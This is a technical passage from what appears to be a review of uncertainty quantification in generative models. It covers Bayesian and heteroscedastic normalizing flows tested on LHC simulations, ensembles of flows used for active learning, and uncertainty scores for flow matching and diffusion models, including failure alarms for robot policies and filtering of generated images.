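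This formula gives σ = 0 in the middle, but the flow's minimum is above zero, so Bellagente and colleagues also let the edges of the ramp vary. If the flow places the upper edge at 1.005 instead of 1, the density has to fall by about 0.01 everywhere to keep the area at 1. Such errors raise the whole σ curve by a constant amount. The formula still does not explain the slight shift from 0.5 to 0.45, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling the lower edge, where the density goes to zero. They leave out the outer tenth of the square on every side because the flow is unstable there and the uncertainties become very large.

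Two other shapes behaved in the same way. For a quadratic ramp, p(x, y) = 3x², a fit that varies the position of the lower edge gives an uncertainty proportional to |x(x − ⅔)|, and the flow's uncertainty also dipped near x = ⅔. For a half-ring with a Gaussian profile, the uncertainty dipped at the top of the ring, because moving a peak slightly sideways hardly changes its height there. Bellagente and colleagues conclude that a flow learns a density as a function with a few adjustable parameters rather than patch by patch. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (Plehn, Butter and colleagues, 2024), a set of lecture notes, says that the network first identifies a family of functions and then adjusts its parameters. It limits the claim to flows, because a GAN has no density to examine in this way.

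The argument for this is good but indirect. Each sampled flow has a total probability of 1, so if its density is above the average in some places, it must be below it in others and cross it somewhere in between. A dip appears only if most of the sampled flows cross the average in the same place. If their errors were independent in each small region, they would cross all over the square and leave no dip.

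The flow's error on the slope is about 0.08, whereas a direct maximum-likelihood fit to 300,000 points would have an error below 0.005. Some of the difference is reasonable, since the flow does not assume that the density is a straight line. But the comparison with a fit explains only the shape of σ(x), and the paper has no pull distribution to test whether the size of σ(x) is right. Ensembles of ordinary flows had a similar spread in smooth regions, but the dips were harder to see in them.

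### More events, and a peak that the error bar misses

To see how the uncertainty depends on the amount of data, Bellagente and colleagues trained on the quadratic ramp with three sample sizes, using the same number of weight updates each time. The table gives their rough readings at x = 0.5, where the density is 0.75. The last column shows the values expected if the uncertainty falls as one over the square root of the sample size, starting from the middle of the range at 10,000 events.

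| Training events | σ | Share of the density | σ expected from 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.11 to 0.15 | 15 to 20% | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 ± 0.03 | 8% | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 4% | 0.013 |

Increasing the number of events a hundredfold reduced the uncertainty by a factor of about four, less than the factor of ten expected from the square-root rule. With 10,000 events, the density was unstable and the dip was hardly visible, so the uncertainty from that run is also unreliable.

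The physics test used simulated production of a Z boson, a heavy particle that decays at once, here into an electron and a positron. The flow learned from about a million simulated events with four independent quantities each. For most distributions, the error band covered the difference between the flow and the simulation. The exception was the invariant mass, which is the mass of the parent particle computed from the electron and the positron. Its distribution has a narrow peak at the mass of the Z, and the flow made this peak too wide and too low by more than the stated uncertainty.

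As in the ring example, the band was so narrow there because most of the variation between sampled flows moved the peak sideways, which gives the smallest uncertainty at the top. All the sampled flows made the peak too wide, so drawing more weights could not reveal that error. Bellagente and colleagues attribute it to the network's limited expressive power, as in the two-moons example. For the positron's energy, events became rare and the flow unstable above about 250 GeV. The uncertainty at first rose along with the error, but near 280 GeV the flow stopped following the true curve and the uncertainty became unreliable too.

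*Generative Networks for Precision Enthusiasts* (2021) extended the test to Z bosons produced with one to three jets, which are sprays of particles from a quark or gluon. As the training set grew from 3,072 to 2.7 million events, the uncertainty shrank over most of the range of one muon's momentum. But flows trained on the smallest sets gave a wrong uncertainty in the far tail, where they had too few events to learn the density or its error. The flows again learned neither the density nor the uncertainty very precisely at the Z peak.

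The same paper separates the model's uncertainty from counting noise. For a histogram bin with an expected count of ⟨n⟩,

σ²_total = ⟨n⟩ + σ²_pred

where σ_pred is the spread of the expected count between sampled flows. Suppose one million generated events put 10,000 in a bin and the flows differ by 2%. Counting noise is 100 events, σ_pred is 200, and the total is 224. With a hundred million events the bin holds a million, counting noise is 1,000, and σ_pred is 20,000, which is still 2%.

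### Statistical and systematic

Errors like the one at the Z peak do not go away with more training data, so physicists call them systematic. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties*, define a statistical uncertainty as one that vanishes with infinite training data and a systematic uncertainty as one that does not. Sources of systematic uncertainty include noise in the data, a network that is too small and a poor training procedure.

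They equate this with the split into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but their own experiments show that the two differ. They trained networks to predict scattering amplitudes, whose squares give the probabilities of collision outcomes, together with an uncertainty for each prediction. The target values were exact numbers from theory, with no noise. The systematic uncertainty was still about 5% of the amplitude for a network with one hidden layer and 0.38% for one with five. It fell to 0.005% for a design that used the symmetries of relativity and the interchangeability of identical particles. None of this uncertainty came from noise in the data, and a better network removed almost all of it. *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes both a network's bias and the error from finite data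 as epistemic.

Bahl and colleagues add that the split between statistical and systematic uncertainty is clear only with plenty of data. A network trained on a small dataset may not use all its capacity, so the uncertainty labelled systematic also falls as data are added.

In LHC simulations, systematic uncertainty is usually larger than statistical uncertainty, because the simulator can produce more training events. A Bayesian flow is poorly suited to estimating this systematic part. The network in the amplitude study was given the correct value for each input and could learn how large its errors were, but a generative model is given only events, without the true density at any of them. *Generative Networks for Precision Enthusiasts* explains that if one adds noise to the events to imitate a systematic error, the flow either learns the noisy distribution as its new target or trains so badly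 that the uncertainty rises for the wrong reason.

### A second network for the error

Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Don't Flow*, solve this by turning the training of a flow into a regression. Assume for the moment that the true density p_true(x) is known. The method trains a flow p_θ(x) together with a second network, which takes x and p_θ(x) and outputs an uncertainty σ(x). Both minimize

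L_het = [p_θ(x) − p_true(x)]² / 2σ²(x) + log σ(x)

This is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density for the true value, without its constant. "Heteroscedastic" means that the spread σ varies from point to point, and the combination is a heteroscedastic flow. As σ grows, the fraction shrinks and the logarithm increases, so for a fixed error δ the loss is lowest at σ = |δ|. With an error of 0.1, for example, the loss is −1.80 at σ = 0.1, −1.00 at σ = 0.05 and −1.48 at σ = 0.2, so a σ of half the error gives a higher loss than a σ of twice the error.

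Where the σ network cannot distinguish the error from random noise, it can learn the error's typical size but not its sign. The best σ there is the root mean square of the error.

The fraction pulls the flow towards the true density with a strength equal to the error divided by σ², so for equal errors the pull is a hundred times weaker where σ is 0.1 than where it is 0.01. Plehn and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the network can ignore what it cannot describe and improve the rest. However, a region with a large σ early in training also gets less correction later. Plehn and colleagues also point out that the loss assumes a single best solution. It does not account for the many different sets of weights that might have fitted equally well, so it needs to be used alongside the Bayesian flow. For that flow, Butter and colleagues use the loss of Bellagente and colleagues, divided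 by the number of training events.

### Noise, learning rate and sample size

They returned to the ramp p = 2x, where the true density is known and can be used for both training and checking. The heteroscedastic flow had 27,676 trainable parameters.

In the first test they multiplied each true density value by 1 plus random Gaussian noise, at levels from 0.25% to 10%. The heteroscedastic flow's σ rose with the noise level. At 10% noise the pulls followed a standard Gaussian over the whole square and in each of several slices of it, so the uncertainty was calibrated locally as well as on average. A Bayesian flow trained on the same noisy values with a squared-error loss did not capture the noise. A weight posterior should behave this way, because noise that averages out over many points leaves little doubt about the best weights, however large it is at each point.

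Without noise, σ was tiny, with a median of 0.00008, and the pulls were no longer Gaussian but formed two peaks, one on either side of zero. The remaining error was a fixed offset between the flow and the truth, and a σ equal to the size of a fixed offset gives a pull of exactly −1 or +1. Bahl and colleagues had described the same effect for amplitudes. The pulls still had a width of about 1, but this implies 68% coverage only if they are Gaussian. If all the pulls lie at ±0.95, a one-σ interval always contains the truth, and if they all lie at ±1.05, it never does.

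The learning rate η, the size of the steps in training, also affected σ. Each step moves the weights slightly at random, with a variance that is in theory proportional to η. The smallest σ on the ramp should therefore grow as √η, and it did for rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. Reducing the rate by a factor of 1,000 lowers the smallest σ by a factor of about 32. Part of the systematic uncertainty thus depends on a training setting that the user could change, though training would take longer.

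Butter and colleagues tested the statistical uncertainty by varying the number of training points, N, from 125 to 512,000. The Bayesian flow's median uncertainty fell as 1/√N, a factor of 64 over this range, while the heteroscedastic flow's median σ stayed constant. They conclude that calling one kind of uncertainty data-driven and the other network-driven "clearly makes no sense", since the systematic uncertainty reflected both noise in the data and jitter in the training.

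Badaracco and colleagues derive the square-root scaling. If a model with P adjustable parameters can represent the truth exactly, the average KL divergence between the truth and the fitted model is about P/2N. The divergence grows with the square of the error in the density, so the error shrinks as √(P/N). If the model cannot represent the truth, the divergence also includes a constant term that more data does not reduce. The derivation requires N to be much larger than P, a condition that the Bayesian flow, with its 21,430 parameters, did not meet for most of the sample sizes. The clean scaling there suggests that far fewer parameters mattered, consistent with the flow behaving like a fit with a few parameters.

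### A classifier in place of the density

Outside toy problems the true density is usually unknown. Butter and colleagues replace it with an approximate density p₀(x) that they can compute, corrected by a classifier. The classifier C does the job of a GAN's discriminator, with events drawn from p₀ in place of the generator's outputs, so the best possible C is p_true / (p_true + p₀). Solving this for the true density gives

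p_true(x) ≈ p₀(x) · C(x) / (1 − C(x))

If p₀ is 0.2 at some point and the classifier outputs 0.6 there, the correction is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the estimate is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Physicists already used such corrections as weights on generated events, as *Generative Networks for Precision Enthusiasts* does to correct the shape of the Z peak, but weighted events are awkward to use in an analysis. Here the heteroscedastic flow is trained with this product as its target, and it then generates unweighted events and supplies a σ.

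On the ramp, they started from a uniform p₀ = 1 and trained the classifier on 25,000 points. The product reproduced the ramp very well, the flow followed it closely, and σ again matched the injected noise.

The method assumes that a classifier is easier to train than a generator. The flow is not trained on the truth, so σ instead gives its distance from the corrected target, and a classifier error passes into the flow without widening σ. The pulls in this part of the ramp test also compare the flow with the target, so they could not reveal such an error.

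### Top quarks in 16 dimensions

The realistic test used pairs of top quarks produced when two gluons collide. Each top quark decays into a bottom quark, a charged lepton and a neutrino, and 16 numbers describe an event. Butter and colleagues generated 100,000 events and kept 20,000 for evaluation. They chose a simplified process for which the simulator can also compute the true density, and used this density only as a check.

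The starting density p₀ came in two versions. For the undertrained version, they stopped the training of a flow after 100 steps, which left it inaccurate in the tails. For the uncorrelated version, they treated most of the angles as independent and uniform and trained a flow on the remaining quantities. Ten classifiers together supplied the correction. Because the density varies over many orders of magnitude, the loss now compared logarithms:

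L_het = [log p_θ(x) − log p_true(x)]² / 2σ²(x) + log σ(x)

A σ of 0.1 therefore means an uncertainty of about 10% in the density.

Starting from the undertrained p₀, the flow agreed with the true distributions to within a few percent for most quantities. The classifier corrected nearly all of p₀'s excess at very small and very large masses of the top-quark pair, but it left deviations of about a percent that carried over to the flow.

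The pulls depended strongly on the choice of p₀. With the undertrained version, they were close to a standard Gaussian both over all events and in the 1% and 5% of events with the largest pair masses, but had longer tails for the smallest masses. With the uncorrelated version, the pulls were centred on zero with a typical width of 1, but had a sharp peak and long tails, most clearly at the extremes of the pair mass. Because the loss assumes Gaussian errors, Butter and colleagues continued with only the undertrained version.

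They also computed coverage at many confidence levels, treating the corrected target as the truth. Coverage for the uncorrelated version deviated significantly from the stated levels at the extremes of the pair mass, where the pulls were asymmetric. For the direction of one lepton, both versions were well calibrated despite long tails in the pulls. Asymmetry harmed calibration more than the tails did, since the tails contain few events.

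Butter and colleagues attribute the good Gaussian shape at large masses to the scarcity of training events there, which makes the target fluctuate at random. The heteroscedastic flow captures these fluctuations as a systematic uncertainty, although more events would reduce them. The two uncertainties therefore overlap in the tails, and adding them in quadrature may count the same lack of data twice.

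Injected noise of 5 to 40% gave the same result as on the ramp. The flow now had a nonzero σ even without noise, but once the square of this σ was subtracted from the square of the measured σ, the remainder followed the noise. After a similar subtraction, the floor of σ again grew as the square root of the learning rate.

### Two network sizes

For the statistical uncertainty, they trained Bayesian flows of two widths on 2,500 to 2.4 million top-quark events. The narrow flow had 64 units per layer and 1.3 million trainable parameters, and the wide one had 256 units per layer and 6.4 million parameters.

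With few events, the wide flow had the larger uncertainty. An ordinary network can switch off an unneeded weight by setting it to zero. A Bayesian network can set the weight's mean to zero, but if the data do not constrain the weight, the spread of its distribution moves to that of the prior, and the weight keeps adding noise to the output. A wide flow has more such weights, so its extra uncertainty reflects the size of the network and the prior, and only partly the lack of data.

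At around 100,000 events, the two flows agreed and followed the 1/√N law. Once the number of events reached the number of parameters, both deviated from it slightly. Butter and colleagues think the Bayesian uncertainty was picking up systematic errors, because the weights also adjust to compensate for what the flow cannot fit.

The 1/√N scaling of the Bayesian uncertainty is weaker evidence of calibration than the pulls of the heteroscedastic flow, because uncertainties that were all half as large as they should be would scale the same way. Bahl and colleagues found such an error in their amplitude networks, where the Bayesian statistical uncertainty was reasonably calibrated with a tenth of the training data but too small by about a factor of two with all of it. Butter and colleagues write in their introduction that no particle physics study had shown correct calibration of the statistical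 uncertainty of a generative network. On the ramp, they found that σ hardly changed for prior widths from 0.01 to 1,000, which rules out one source of error. But they report no pulls for the statistical uncertainty, so its absolute size remains untested in their work too. Other groups have tested it for Bayesian continuous flows.

### Errors that the training data share

Both flows are trained as if the simulator were correct. If its physics is wrong, the training events and the classifier's target share the same error, and neither uncertainty includes it. Physicists handle such cases with nuisance parameters, quantities they do not want to measure but whose uncertainty affects the result.

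*Generative Networks for Precision Enthusiasts* trains a flow on several versions of the data and gives it the parameter as an extra input. In its example, each event gets a weight that depends on the momentum p_T of the leading jet across the beam:

w = 1 + a · ((p_T − 15 GeV) / 100 GeV)²

With a = 1, an event at 65 GeV has a weight of 1.25 and one at 115 GeV has a weight of 2. Once the flow has learned the dependence on a, a physicist draws values of a from their assumed distribution and generates events for each. The spread of the resulting histograms is the uncertainty due to a, including its effects on other quantities correlated with the jet's momentum.

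Butter and colleagues did this with the mass of the top quark, which they varied from 167 to 179 GeV. The conditional flow agreed with the simulator for each mass, and also when they drew the mass from a Gaussian around 173 GeV. They then trained a flow that did not receive the mass as an input, so that the variation had to appear in σ. After subtraction of the usual baseline, the added uncertainty in the log density was

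σ_m-part ≈ 1.013 · σ_m^0.873

where σ_m is the width of the mass distribution in GeV. An uncertainty of 0.5 GeV in the mass adds 0.55, and 2 GeV adds 1.86. These are large numbers. In a density with narrow mass peaks, a shift of one GeV can change the value at a point by a factor of e or more. Unlike the noise and learning-rate laws, this one is a fit to the results with no prediction behind it, so it cannot be carried over to another process.

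Including these uncertainties in a final measurement is a separate difficulty. An LHC analysis usually fits the data with a likelihood and lets the nuisance parameters vary within their uncertainties to find the best agreement. Badaracco and colleagues object that such a fit needs a family of densities with a few parameters, which the spread of a Bayesian network does not provide, so a physicist can draw the error band but has no parameters to vary in the fit. Their method avoids neural networks and describes the density as a sum of Gaussians, whose parameter errors they can compute and pass to the fit. It suits data with few dimensions, since the number of parameters grows with the square of the dimension.

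*Profiling systematic uncertainties in Simulation-Based Inference with Factorizable Normalizing Flows* (2026) uses normalizing flows to model the effect of the nuisance parameters, with a separate transformation for each source of systematic error. It learns these transformations for all parameter values in a single training. It estimates statistical uncertainty with an ensemble of flows trained on randomly reweighted copies of the data. In a synthetic test with two sources of systematic error, the method recovered the distortion introduced into the data and gave a combined uncertainty.

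## Ensembles of flows and uncertainty in flow matching models

The Bayesian flows used in physics have twice as many trainable parameters as ordinary flows. In *Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling*, Berry and Meger (2023) build an ensemble more simply from one network, using five dropout masks fixed before training. Each mask defines a member that uses about half of the units and trains on its own random resample of the data. The members share many of their weights, so they need less memory and compute than five separate flows. An average can include all five members, whereas Monte Carlo dropout samples only a few of an enormous number of possible masks.

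These conditional flows map an input x, such as a robot's position and next action, to a distribution over the outcome y. The epistemic uncertainty at x is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of ensemble member.

### Mutual information in the base distribution

Berry and Meger built two versions of the ensemble. In Nflows Out, every member has its own transformation from the base distribution to the outcome. In Nflows Base, all members share one transformation g, and the masks act only on a small network that computes the mean and covariance of the base Gaussian. An outcome is y = g(b, x), where b is sampled from one member's Gaussian.

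Sharing g makes the mutual information easier to compute. With M members,

I = (1/M) Σ_w ∫ p(y|x, w) log [ p(y|x, w) / p(y|x) ] dy

where p(y|x) is the average of the members' densities. By the change-of-variables formula, each member's density at y is its base density times a volume factor. The factor depends only on g, so it is the same above and below the fraction line and cancels. The mutual information between b and the member therefore equals the mutual information between y and the member.

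For example, three members with base Gaussians of means 1, 2 and 3 and variance 1 have the mutual information of 0.25 nats found earlier. If g is the exponential function, the outcomes are skewed, with means of about 4.5, 12 and 33. The mutual information is still 0.25 nats, but the variance of the means rises from 0.67 to about 146.

The entropy of each base Gaussian has a simple formula, so the aleatoric part needs no sampling. The entropy of the mixture of the five Gaussians has no such formula, so Berry and Meger estimated it from 1,000 random points per input, while Nflows Out needed 5,000. Nflows Base saved about 45 seconds per round of data selection on one-dimensional problems and 161 seconds on the largest one. Its drawback is that the members share the transformation, so they can disagree only about the base Gaussian.

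### Choosing which data to collect

Berry and Meger tested the uncertainty estimates with active learning, in which a model picks its own training data. Each model started with 100 or 200 examples. In each round it scored 1,000 new inputs and added the 10 with the highest epistemic uncertainty to its training set. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and measured the KL divergence from the true distribution of outcomes to the model's, averaged over 50 test inputs.

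Two of the five problems were one-dimensional: a sine curve with noise of varying width, and a curve with two branches. Wet Chicken simulates a canoe near a waterfall, where the next position is either slightly farther along or, after a fall, back at the start. Pendulum and Hopper (a one-legged robot) are standard simulations, here with added noise that has eleven peaks. For the last three problems, the training data came from random actions and the test data from a trained controller, so the test inputs were partly unfamiliar.

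The baselines were a Gaussian process, an ensemble of networks that each output a Gaussian, Monte Carlo dropout, and a single flow that picked inputs by total entropy. These are the KL divergences after 100 rounds:

| Problem | Gaussian process | Gaussian ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Single flow | Nflows Out | Nflows Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curve | 1.33 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
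| Two branches | 2.30 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Wet Chicken | 7.71 | 7.55 | 7.97 | 8.06 | 6.73 | 5.93 |
| Pendulum | 24.67 | 26.04 | 29.00 | 23.90 | 23.09 | 21.93 |
| Hopper | 112.27 | 118.40 | 125.21 | 119.97 | 107.74 | 108.71 |

The flow ensembles did best throughout, but only part of this is due to their uncertainties. A network that outputs one Gaussian can't fit two branches, whatever data it is trained on. The single flow can fit them, but total entropy is a poor criterion for choosing data because it favours inputs with noisy outcomes. On the two-branch problem, Berry and Meger also trained the same flow ensembles with different selection rules. Epistemic uncertainty worked best, and random selection beat both total and aleatoric uncertainty. This comparison is the cleanest evidence that the epistemic estimate is useful, but it covers only one problem. On Hopper, the ensembles'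 lead over the Gaussian process was only about 4%, and the Gaussian process had a slightly higher log-likelihood.

### Distances instead of samples

Monte Carlo estimates of entropy need more and more samples as the number of output dimensions grows. Berry and Meger (2023), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators*, removed the remaining sampling from Nflows Base. They estimated the mutual information from the distances D between pairs of members:

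I ≈ −(1/M) Σᵢ log [ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−D(pᵢ, pⱼ)) ]

If all members agree, every distance is zero and so is the estimate. If no two members overlap, only each member's distance to itself is zero, and the estimate is log M, the largest value mutual information can take.

The estimate is never below the true mutual information with the KL divergence, and never above it with the Bhattacharyya distance, −log ∫ √(pᵢ pⱼ) dy. Both distances have closed-form formulas for Gaussians, and because g cancels again, Berry and Meger could apply them in the base distribution. For two Gaussians of variance 1 whose means are d apart, the KL divergence is d²/2 and the Bhattacharyya distance is d²/8. In the example with means 1, 2 and 3, the KL estimate is 0.46 and the Bhattacharyya estimate is 0.15, while the true value is 0.25.

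An error of this size would matter if a user needed the uncertainty in nats, but active learning only needs to rank inputs by uncertainty, and the estimators preserved that ranking in the one-dimensional tests. The estimators were also 10 to 100 times faster than sampling. The number of distances grows with the square of the ensemble size, but an ensemble of five requires only 20 KL divergences, or 10 Bhattacharyya distances because these are symmetric.

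The speed let the distance estimators score 10,000 candidate inputs per round, while the sampling method scored 1,000, and only 100 on Humanoid, a simulated robot with 257 output dimensions. This table gives the root mean squared error on test data after 100 rounds:

| Problem | Random choice | Sampling | KL estimate | Bhattacharyya estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curve | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.55 |
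| Pendulum | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hopper | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Humanoid | 6.59 | 10.71 | 3.40 | 3.37 |

On the environments up to Hopper, the distance estimators matched sampling with far less compute. On Ant, no method clearly beat random choice. The gain was largest on Humanoid, but the sampling method had only a hundredth as many candidates there, so the result reflects both accuracy and speed. Four published active-learning methods that scored the same 10,000 candidates ended with an error of about 11, worse than random choice. The log-likelihood on Humanoid did not improve as data were added. Berry and Meger attribute this to densities so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which leaves squared error as the only usable measure on Humanoid, their hardest problem.

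### How flow matching works

In flow matching, a network v learns the velocity field that carries noise at time s = 0 to a sample at s = 1. Each training step draws a noise point x₀, a data point x₁ and a time s, and then places a point on the straight line between the two:

x_s = (1 − s) x₀ + s x₁,  loss = E ‖v(x_s, s) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

The target x₁ − x₀ is the velocity of a point that travels along that line in one unit of time.

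Lines between different noise–data pairs cross, so the same point can have several target velocities. Suppose the data are −1 and +1 with equal probability. At s = ½, the point 0.3 lies on the line from −0.4 to +1, with velocity 1.4, and on the line from 1.6 to −1, with velocity −2.6. Gaussian noise is more likely to fall near −0.4 than near 1.6, so the first case makes up 77% of the training examples at that point. The weighted average of the two velocities, 0.47, minimizes the squared error. A network that outputs the corresponding average at every point and time reproduces the data distribution exactly, even though it matches almost none of its individual targets.

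A flow matching model generates a sample by starting from noise and taking small steps, x ← x + v(x, s) δs, where v is the learned velocity field. Computing a density takes much more work because it also requires integrating the divergence of v along the path. In high dimensions this is too slow for the entropy estimates used with the earlier flow ensembles, so the three methods below work with velocities or generated samples instead.

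### Disagreement between velocity fields

Many robots now run on generalist policies, large networks that turn camera images, joint positions and a written instruction into the next movements, often with a flow matching model as the last stage. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, estimate the epistemic uncertainty of such a policy from how much the velocity fields of a small ensemble differ. They proved that for two flow matching distributions with velocity fields u₁ and u₂,

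KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁(x_s) − u₂(x_s)‖² ds

E averages over the points that the first model's samples pass through at time s. Two Gaussians of variance 1 with means 0 and 1 provide a check. Their velocities differ by 1 at s = 0 and s = ½, and by 0 at s = 1. The integral is 0.5, which is the KL divergence between them.

The score for an input is the average of this quantity over all pairs of different members. To compute it, the algorithm moves a batch of noise points with one member's field, evaluates the other members' fields at the same points, and sums the weighted squared differences. The result estimates a loose upper bound on the mutual information. For the three Gaussians with means 1, 2 and 3, the bound is 1.0 and the mutual information is 0.25. But the score has no upper limit, whereas the mutual information cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats with two members, the number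 Römer and colleagues used.

The weight s/(1 − s) is 0 at the start and grows without limit as s approaches 1. With steps of 0.1, the last step has a weight of 9 and would supply almost half of the score if the fields differed equally at every step.

The score has no aleatoric part, since it is zero for two identical models however varied their actions are. Training several such policies from scratch would take too much compute, so Römer and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained policy twice, with the data in a different order each time. This weakens the score, because the two copies share everything they got from pretraining, including its mistakes.

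They first tested whether the score tracks success on LIBERO-Long, a simulated benchmark of ten multi-step household tasks. For three policies with 550 million to 6 billion parameters, they ranked the tasks by uncertainty in the opening scene and by success rate. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that success always falls as uncertainty rises. The score's correlations were 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 on the three policies, compared with 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12 for the plain distance between the actions that the two members generated.

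Römer and colleagues next tested the score as an alarm during operation. They set the threshold from 10 or 20 successful runs per task, so they needed no examples of failure. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that do not, was 64% on a simple pushing task, 79% on a benchmark with altered scenes and 73% on a real robot arm. The average of 72% was 8 points above the best alternative, a flow that scored how unusual the observations were. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The score raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, against 58% for the flow, which raised more false alarms because a capable policy often succeeds in unfamiliar scenes. If both averages cover the same runs, the score detected only about 63% of failures.

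They also used the score to decide which tasks a human expert should demonstrate. Tasks with higher average uncertainty were chosen more often, and within each task the expert started from the most uncertain scene. After 150 demonstrations on three real tasks, the average success rate was 47%, compared with 22% to 39% for other ways of choosing demonstrations. In simulation, the method beat the best alternative by 2 to 5 points.

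In its standard form, the score added 89 milliseconds to each prediction on the real robot, so each prediction took 1.53 times as long. Computing the score at a single time step from a single noise point cut the added time to 32 milliseconds and lowered the balanced accuracy from 73% to 70%. Using four ensemble members raised the accuracy to 78% but took 251 milliseconds. Adding random noise to the weights of one policy, which avoids fine-tuning a second, still gave an accuracy of 68%. Römer and colleagues warn that the opening scene is an imperfect guide, because a task can look simple but involve difficult contact between objects.

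### A variance for every velocity

*Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (Lao Beyer and Karaman, 2026) estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. Its method, UA-Flow, adds a second output to the network, a standard deviation σ for each component of the velocity. It trains both outputs with the loss that Butter and colleagues used for their heteroscedastic flow, (error)²/(2σ²) + log σ.

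Applied directly, this loss would give the wrong σ. In the example with data at −1 and +1, a perfect network outputs 0.47, but its targets are 1.4 and −2.6, which have a variance of 2.85 around that value. The network would report this variance although it has made no error. Lao Beyer and Karaman therefore add a correction to the squared error:

U = û² − (x₁ − x₀)²

Here û is the average velocity at the point, estimated from the other examples in the training batch, each weighted by how likely it is to have led there. With a perfect û, the correction on average removes the spread of the targets and leaves only the network's squared error. At the start of generation, where the correction is largest, a batch of two examples recovered only 17% of it and a batch of 1,024 recovered 78%.

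UA-Flow is thus meant to measure model error, whether it comes from too little data, too small a network or poor training. For images, however, the correction was almost zero after the first tenth of the path, because with thousands of dimensions only one training image is close enough to have produced a given noisy point. Images outside the training set might also have produced that point. A network that generalizes well accounts for them, so its prediction differs from the one training image, and σ includes that difference as error although some of it is ambiguity in the data. UA-Flow therefore mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and because it uses a single set of weights, it can't show how much another training run would have differed.

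To turn σ into an uncertainty for a finished sample, UA-Flow propagates a variance along the path. It starts at zero for a given noise point, and each step of length Δt updates it, separately for each component:

Var ← Var + (σ Δt)² + 2Δt · J · Var

J is the rate at which a component's velocity changes with that component. Suppose the variance is 0.04, σ is 0.5 and Δt is 0.1. If J = 1, the flow pushes neighbouring points apart and the variance grows to 0.0505. If J = −1, the flow pulls them together and the variance shrinks to 0.0345.

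The rule treats the errors at successive steps as independent, so they partly cancel. With J = 0 and σ = 0.5 throughout, the final standard deviation is 0.16 with ten steps and 0.07 with fifty, while an error of 0.5 with the same sign at every step would shift the sample by 0.5. The estimated uncertainty therefore depends on the number of steps, although samples generated with the same number can still be compared.

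Lao Beyer and Karaman tested this ranking by uncertainty by generating 100,000 images per dataset, discarding the most uncertain 10 to 50%, and computing the Fréchet inception distance of the rest. They also measured precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that resemble generated ones. Filtering raised precision and lowered recall. The distance improved on ImageNet but got worse on CIFAR-10, where the images were already good, because the loss of variety outweighed the gain in quality.

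The uncertainty of small image patches also rose with their distance from real patches, with rank correlations of 0.61 on CIFAR-10 and 0.54 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. BayesDiff, an earlier method that also propagates a variance through generation but takes it from a Laplace approximation, reached correlations of 0.51 and 0.18. Distance from real images is a reasonable proxy for error, but a good image that is rare is also far from the others.

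In a test closer to calibration, they added noise to real images, had the flow restore them, and used the originals as the correct answers. The calibration error was 0.133 for images halfway to noise and 0.028 for slightly noisy ones. A correction fitted afterwards reduced these to 0.007 and 0.001. The raw uncertainties therefore need rescaling before they can be read as error sizes.

UA-Flow can start from an existing flow matching model, and it added about 25% to the computation for an ImageNet image and 36% for a CIFAR-10 image. On the simple robot pushing task, stopping every run whose uncertainty exceeded a strict threshold raised the success rate of the remaining runs from 62.7% to 91.0%, but it stopped 88% of the runs. A looser threshold that stopped 29% of the runs raised the success rate only to 66.8%.

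### The same noise under different weights

The last-layer Laplace method in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* came out of work on diffusion models, but it also applies to flow matching. For each generated image it goes through these steps:

1. Generate the image from a noise vector with the trained weights.
2. Draw five sets of last-layer weights from the Laplace posterior and generate five more images from the same noise.
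3. Convert all six images to vectors with CLIP, a network that places images with similar content close together.
4. Fit a Gaussian to the vectors and take its entropy as the uncertainty.

The images are all generated from the same noise and differ only because the weights differ, so the score measures epistemic uncertainty. Comparing the images with CLIP keeps trivial differences from affecting the score. When the same method compared pixels, it mostly marked images with cluttered backgrounds as uncertain, as did BayesDiff.

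The main test generated 12,000 ImageNet images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. The table shows the results for one diffusion model. The realism score in the table measures how close an image is to a set of real images, without using uncertainty.

| Selection of 10,000 images | Fréchet inception distance | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 |
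| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 |
| Laplace with CLIP | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Laplace with CLIP and realism score | 7.60 | 68.3 | 69.8 |

The uncertainty score clearly beat BayesDiff. The realism score gave much higher precision than the uncertainty score and a similar distance. The two scores correlated only weakly, and combining them gave the lowest distance in the table, so the disagreement between weights adds information that closeness to real images doesn't provide. Part of the effect comes from a change in the mix of classes, since classes with higher average uncertainty lose more images. On a flow matching model, the same filtering lowered the distance from 11.80 to 10.48 and raised precision from 61.0% to 64.7%.

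On another diffusion model, selecting images by uncertainty gave a distance of 10.14, compared with 11.31 for random selection. Selecting by the model's own likelihood gave 11.86, no better than random. The images with the highest likelihood were simple ones with clean backgrounds, and this bias toward simple images is also why likelihood fails to detect out-of-distribution images.

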